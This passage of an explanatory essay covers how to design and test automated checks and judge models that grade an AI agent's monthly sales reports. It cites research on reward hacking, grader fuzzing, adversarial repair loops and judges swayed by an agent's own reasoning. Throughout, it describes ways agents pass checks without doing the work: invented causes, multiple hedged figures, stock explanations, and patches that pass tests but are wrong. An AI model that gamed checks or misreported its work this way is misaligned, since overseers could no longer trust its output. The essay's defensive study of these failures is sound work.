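- correct tables with an invented explanation, such as a successful spring promotion

Some of these would be shortcuts and others honest mistakes. The judge can accept them all because it never compares the report with the file.

### Rules computed from the file

The first hard rule makes that comparison. A program removes the duplicates, calculates net sales and the total for each category, and looks for those figures in the report. The rule rejects the first four bad reports on the list.

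The task description now has to define net sales, or the rule will reject honest work. Anthropic's test, that two experts should agree on the verdict, is a good way to find missing definitions. If two accountants disagree about whether a March refund for a February purchase belongs in March, the description has to specify how to count it.

An agent can still pass by calculating the required totals with a few lines of code and pasting them into February's text. The second rule therefore requires the agent to list every number in the report with the calculation behind it, such as "sum of amounts, garden category, 1 to 7 March", in a form that a program can run. The program repeats each calculation and rejects the report if any number is missing from the list or doesn't match the result.

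An agent can easily get around this rule by avoiding numbers. "Garden products performed strongly", for example, contains no figure to trace. A third rule can require the report to name the three categories whose sales changed most since February and give the amounts. A program can work out both from the two files.

Charts need their own rule because a program can't easily tell what a picture shows. The rule should require the agent to submit a spreadsheet in which the charts draw on cells, so that a program can compare every plotted value with the tables. It should also require bars to start at zero, because a chart with correct values can still mislead. If net sales were $174,000 in February and rose 2.6 percent the next month, a bar chart whose axis starts at $170,000 would make the rise look like a doubling.

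### Rules about what must be absent

An agent can meet every rule so far by adding material, and rubrics made up mostly of such rules have rewarded long answers that contained more errors. The company therefore adds limits. The report may not exceed two pages, contain placeholder text, mention months other than the two it compares, or comment on its own accuracy.

Ideally, the rule would also ban unsupported explanations, but no program can enforce that ban reliably. If a program banned the word "because", the agent would write "thanks to" instead.

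An agent can now pass by doing no more than a short program could, which is to fill in a template: "Net sales rose by 2.6 percent, led by garden products." If that is all the company wanted, it could use the short program and save the cost of an agent. If it wants more, it has to say what the template leaves out. For example, one customer's bulk order might account for the whole rise, and the manager would want to know that before ordering more stock.

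### Changing the file to see whether the report changes

*Metamorphic testing* is a way to check a program when nobody knows the correct output. As *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the method runs the program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. If the report gives net sales of T(x) for file x, doubling every amount in x should give 2T(x), and adding a refund of r to x should give T(x) − r.

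| Change to the file | What should happen to the report | A bad report that this exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the rows | All figures stay the same | Totals from the first 1,000 rows |
| Double every amount | Totals double, percentages stay the same | February's figures |
| Add a $250 refund | Net sales fall by $250 | Refunds added to sales |
| Swap the names of the best-selling category and another | The text names a different best seller | Text written without looking at the tables |

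One change is not enough. A report that adds refunds to sales instead of subtracting them passes both the shuffling and doubling tests, because the error is the same each time.

The first rule already catches wrong totals, so altered files are most useful for statements that no program recalculates, such as a sentence about which category did best. They work on the same principle as renaming the trains in the logic puzzles.

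The work this test takes depends on what the agent delivers. *SpreadsheetBench* (2024) applies one solution to several spreadsheets that have a similar structure but different values. If the sales report is a spreadsheet with working formulas, the company can apply it to each altered file in seconds. If the agent writes the text afresh each time, the company has to run the agent again on each file, and the wording will vary even when nothing is wrong. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) avoids a similar problem by comparing the final state of the system, such as a booked meeting, and ignoring wording. For the sales report, the company can likewise compare the figures, the named categories and whether sales rose or fell.

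An agent could still attach a stock explanation to correct figures, blaming the weather whenever sales fall and crediting the staff whenever sales rise. The report would change as it should when the file changes.

### Testing the check on reports with known verdicts

The rules are software and may contain bugs. Before using them, the company should collect reports that it knows should pass or fail, and run the rules on all of them. The bad reports should include an empty template, a copy of February's report, and reports with a single planted error. The good ones should include unusual layouts, rounded figures, and a month in which refunds exceeded sales.

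Suppose the company collects 40 good reports and 40 bad ones, and the first version of the check accepts 5 of the bad reports and rejects 8 of the good ones. Several of the bad reports it accepts give three values for net sales, one with refunds subtracted, one with refunds added and one with refunds ignored. They pass because each value is traceable and the program finds the correct one among them. The company can fix this by requiring a single figure in a named cell and telling the agent which cell to use.

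Most of the wrongful rejections involve net sales written as "$178.5k". The company could accept any figure correctly rounded to at least three significant figures. Without that minimum, "$0.2 million" would pass, and an agent could use it for any month with sales between $150,000 and $250,000.

These counts show which rules need work, but they don't predict what share of reports will be hacked when the rules are in use, because the agent won't produce good and bad reports in equal numbers.

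The transaction files should vary too, and some should describe a month in which nothing much happened. If something alarming happens in every file, an agent that always raises an alarm will do well. Anthropic recommends balanced test sets, which test a behaviour both where it should occur and where it shouldn't. For example, an agent tested only on whether it searches the web when it should may end up searching for almost everything.

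The company can also ask a strong model to write reports that pass without doing the work. The choice of model makes a large difference, as Rajan (2026) found in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, using 49 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 found patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution on 22.4 percent of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8 percent.

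Some apparent attacks are honest solutions. When Rajan did not show Sonnet 5.5 any of the reference solution, 31 percent of its passing patches were the reference solution anyway. For a small bug, the real fix can be the shortest way to pass. An agent told to fake a sales report might also add up the figures in the file correctly, so someone has to check that each "bad" report is really bad.

### Fuzzing a grader before training

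*Fuzzing* means giving a program many generated inputs, often malformed ones, to find those it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, June 2026) applied fuzzing to graders for RLVR so that developers could find the graders' errors before a model did.

Ray started with simple tasks in arithmetic, tool calls and Python. The tool calls were requests to another program, written in a structured text format called JSON. A script altered answers in set ways, such as giving two contradictory results or printing the expected output without computing it. Each altered answer was labeled right or wrong. Ray then ran the same answers through a loose grader with deliberate bugs and a strict one. Answers that only the loose grader accepted pointed to missing rules.

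Over ten runs, the loose graders accepted an average of 83 percent of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls and 56 percent of the wrong programs. The strict graders accepted none. Ray also added the missing rules one at a time to see how many wrong answers still passed.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted at first | After each added rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 of 120 | Marked final answer: 28; no contradictory answers: 28; tight tolerance: 0 |
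| Tool calls | 437 of 500 | Right tool: 374; right values: 187; no extra fields: 124; no duplicate fields: 62; no surrounding text: 0 |
| Python | 55 of 100 | Ignore printed text: 26; hidden tests: 0; right function name: 0; time limit: 0 |

The figures depend on the order of the rules. The ban on contradictory answers seems useless in the table, possibly because the rule before it had already removed the cases it would have caught.

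The errors were also easy to find by trial and error. One search program chose from a fixed set of answer templates and received only the rewards as feedback. In 94 of 100 trials, it needed at most two tries to find a wrong arithmetic answer that passed. Another search program kept and altered the arithmetic templates with the highest rewards. Its average reward reached 0.97, but the strict grader accepted only 15 percent of its answers. When the strict grader supplied the reward instead, the average reward was 0.76 and the grader accepted 76 percent of the answers.

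The strict graders' perfect results are less impressive than they look because Ray had planted the bugs and written the strict graders to fix them, which made success likely. The main sets of tool calls and programs also contained no right answers, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored just as well. The experiments didn't train a language model, so they don't show how quickly a model would find such errors.

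Tests of existing software were more informative. Math-verify, a widely available answer checker, accepted all 40 right answers and 10 of 60 wrong ones. A stricter checker accepted the same 40 and none of the wrong ones. Rejecting those ten wrong answers was an improvement, though Ray presents the fall from 50 accepted answers to 40 as a drawback of strictness. The likelier drawback is that the stricter checker could parse only 76 percent of the answers, compared with 90 percent for math-verify, so it might reject right answers in other formats.

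A third checker, jsonschema, rejected all 80 bad tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. The sales checker could look equally strict if it crashed on every unusual file, so it should record why it rejects a report.

### Repairs that reject honest work

Developers can automate the cycle of attack and repair. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent tries to pass the check without doing the task and another repairs it. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the repair only if the solver passes.

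The repairs cut the success rate of publicly known attacks from 62 percent to zero on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, but only from 50 to 39 percent on Terminal Bench. KernelBench uses the same grading program for all its tasks, so one repair can protect many of them.

To save time on KernelBench, the researchers replaced the honest solver with a fixed reference solution. The repairs then blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code, and nobody noticed because the reference solution did not load code that way. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is solvable and the grader works. But a grader can accept that solution and still reject other valid ones, so the sales checker also needs to be tested on good reports in several forms.

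In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) accept a repair only if it passes three tests. A model must approve the change, the new check must accept stored examples of honest work, and a fresh agent must solve the task without seeing the check. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, as percentages of attempts. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, made the repairs.

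| Version of the check | Ordinary attempts that passed | Attacks that passed | Attacks that passed when the attacker could read the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Grader isolated, no other repairs | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| Single repair, no gates | 83.0 | 18.6 | 72.5 |
| Single repair, with gates | 93.8 | 24.5 | 83.3 |
| Repeated repairs, with gates | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

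The single repair, made without gates, stopped more attacks but lowered the success rate of ordinary attempts by about 10 percentage points. Repeated repairs with gates stopped even more attacks and lowered that rate by only about 2 points. An attacker that could read the final check still succeeded in most attempts, so the company should assume that an agent with the sales rules in its folder will find a way past some of them.

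Running a repair is a more reliable test than asking a model whether it works. Rajan found that 61.9 percent of model-written repair tests failed on the reference solution, so they would have rejected correct work. In 61 cases, a judge model judged that a test blocked an attack and running the test could check this. The model was wrong in 30 of them. It counted seven tasks as repaired, but only one was. The company should therefore rerun the check on all 80 stored reports after each change to the sales rules.

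### A soft judgement for what remains

The hard rules do not catch every fault. A sentence may cite a correct figure but mislabel it, for instance by presenting garden sales as online sales. The explanation may not follow from the data, or the report may omit what the manager needs to know. A judge model can look for such faults after the report has passed the hard rules. Its verdict should be kept separate from theirs, so that good writing cannot make up for a wrong total.

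The judge needs the evidence as well as the report. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, changed the material given to judge models while keeping the models and instructions the same. In one case, an AI system was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and it answered that its sources did not include this information. A judge given only this careful-sounding answer found no error in any of three attempts. When it was also given the sources, it pointed out that one of them included a price range.

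On a benchmark of claims checked against source documents, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The score averages the share of faulty claims the judge flagged and the share of sound claims it left alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The most expensive judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the worst judge with the source scored higher than the best one without it.

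The judge may not need the whole source. In one of the experiments, judges given only the most relevant 11 percent of the text found 98 percent of the errors that judges found with all of it. For the sales report, the program's own tables and a few large transactions might be enough, though Kumar and colleagues tested text, not transaction files.

Showing the judge a model answer can lower its precision, which is the share of its complaints that point to real errors. On news summaries, giving the judge the article improved precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82 percent of that improvement. An article or a month's sales can be summarised well in many ways, so a judge shown an ideal report could complain about harmless differences.

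The judge should not see the agent's account of its work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting only the agent's reasoning, while leaving its actions and their results unchanged, made judge models considerably more likely to conclude that the agent had succeeded. Telling the judges to distrust the reasoning did not fully solve the problem, nor did giving them rubrics or more compute.

A log of what an agent received is better evidence of what it read than the agent's own account. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) records which files' contents reached an agent, then has a judge compare this record with what the agent says it read. If an agent says its sales report covers all 4,212 rows, the company can check this against a log of the rows the agent received.

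The judge's comments can also make the agent's work worse if the agent uses them to revise it. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a model's answers met 84 percent of the constraints in their instructions. After the model revised them using comments from a judge that could not see the task, they met 70 percent. When the model was only told to revise, its answers met 87 percent, and when it was given an exact list of the constraints it had missed, they met 90 percent. The sales checker can produce such a list for its hard rules, so the agent should get that list first.

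Once the judge is in place, an easy way to pass is to invent a cause that fits the data, such as roadworks outside the shop. The file doesn't mention roads, so the judge can't check the claim, though somebody who knows the shop can. The judge may therefore accept it unless instructed to reject all outside causes.

### Auditing a sample of what passes

People can't check every report, but they can check a random sample of those that pass. Suppose they examine 60 and find no errors. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the upper limit on the true error rate when n independent cases show no errors:

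1 − α^(1/n),

where α is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. For n = 60, the limit is 4.9 percent. The true hacked share may well be much lower, but 60 clean reports cannot rule out that about one accepted report in 20 is bad. A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 5 percent.

Financial auditors use the same arithmetic. A table from the American accountants' institute AICPA, reproduced by McGraw Hill, gives the limit for 300 items as 1.0 percent if the auditor finds no errors, 1.6 percent for one error and 2.1 percent for two. HUD (2011), an audit guide for US housing programmes, allows 90 percent confidence, at which auditors need 48 items without an exception to support a limit of 5 percent.

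The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor notices only four in five, the limit for 60 clean reports rises to about 6.1 percent. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, so 60 figures from one report don't count as 60 independent cases, because a single misreading of the file could affect them all.

At 20 minutes each, 60 reports take 20 hours to audit and 300 take 100 hours. The company could spread the work by auditing five reports a month, but the result after a year would be valid only if neither the agent nor the check had changed. It should also audit some rejected reports, since an audit of accepted ones would miss wrongful rejections. If a developer also trains the agent on the check, the developer can use the audit results to correct the training.

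### Published advice and what it costs

Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains how to use a feature in which a separate grader checks an agent's work against a rubric. It gives similar advice, telling users to replace "The data looks good" with a criterion such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values". Two people would apply the second criterion in the same way, but a column of zeros would meet it. The sales rules also compare the values with the source.

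*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), Anthropic's worked example of the feature, comes closer to this. Nowicki and Bhat warn that by default a grader tends to approve everything, and advise making it produce evidence before it passes an item. Their agent wrote a brief on the economics of charging electric cars. The grader opened each cited page, searched for the quoted words, and rejected the first two drafts. The second draft failed because it took a company's net loss from a press release rather than its annual or quarterly report. The third draft cited a better source for the same figure, $126.7 million, and passed about 13 minutes after the start.

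This is a single demonstration with no comparison. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the feature raised task success by up to 10 points over ordinary prompting in internal tests, but that figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rubric, the separate grader, or the extra attempts.

Anthropic presents its advice on reference solutions, agreement between experts and balanced sets as lessons from practice, along with its suggestion that teams without a rubric start from a known good example. The evidence is stronger for giving the judge the source, withholding the agent's reasoning and testing repairs on honest work, because experiments compared these steps with the alternatives, although none of the experiments used monthly sales reports.

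Writing and testing rules mostly takes expert time. *Finch*, a benchmark of spreadsheet and accounting work, took more than 700 expert hours for 384 tasks, or nearly two hours per task. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* uses 1,475 criteria for 100 month-end tasks, or about 15 per task. Rajan reports that repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro took 404 engineer-hours. Rajan's own checks on SWE-bench Verified cost only $14.36 in model use.

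Work on a rule continues after training starts. *Avalon-M1*'s developers audited their training environments before the run, but still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during it. Some environments revealed hidden test names, and others contained tasks with no description.

A stricter check may also bring little benefit in training, as Zhang found when replacing the leaky Python tests.

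The chain of shops can spread this work over 2,400 reports a year. If there were only one report, a person could check it against the transaction file faster than anyone could write the rules.
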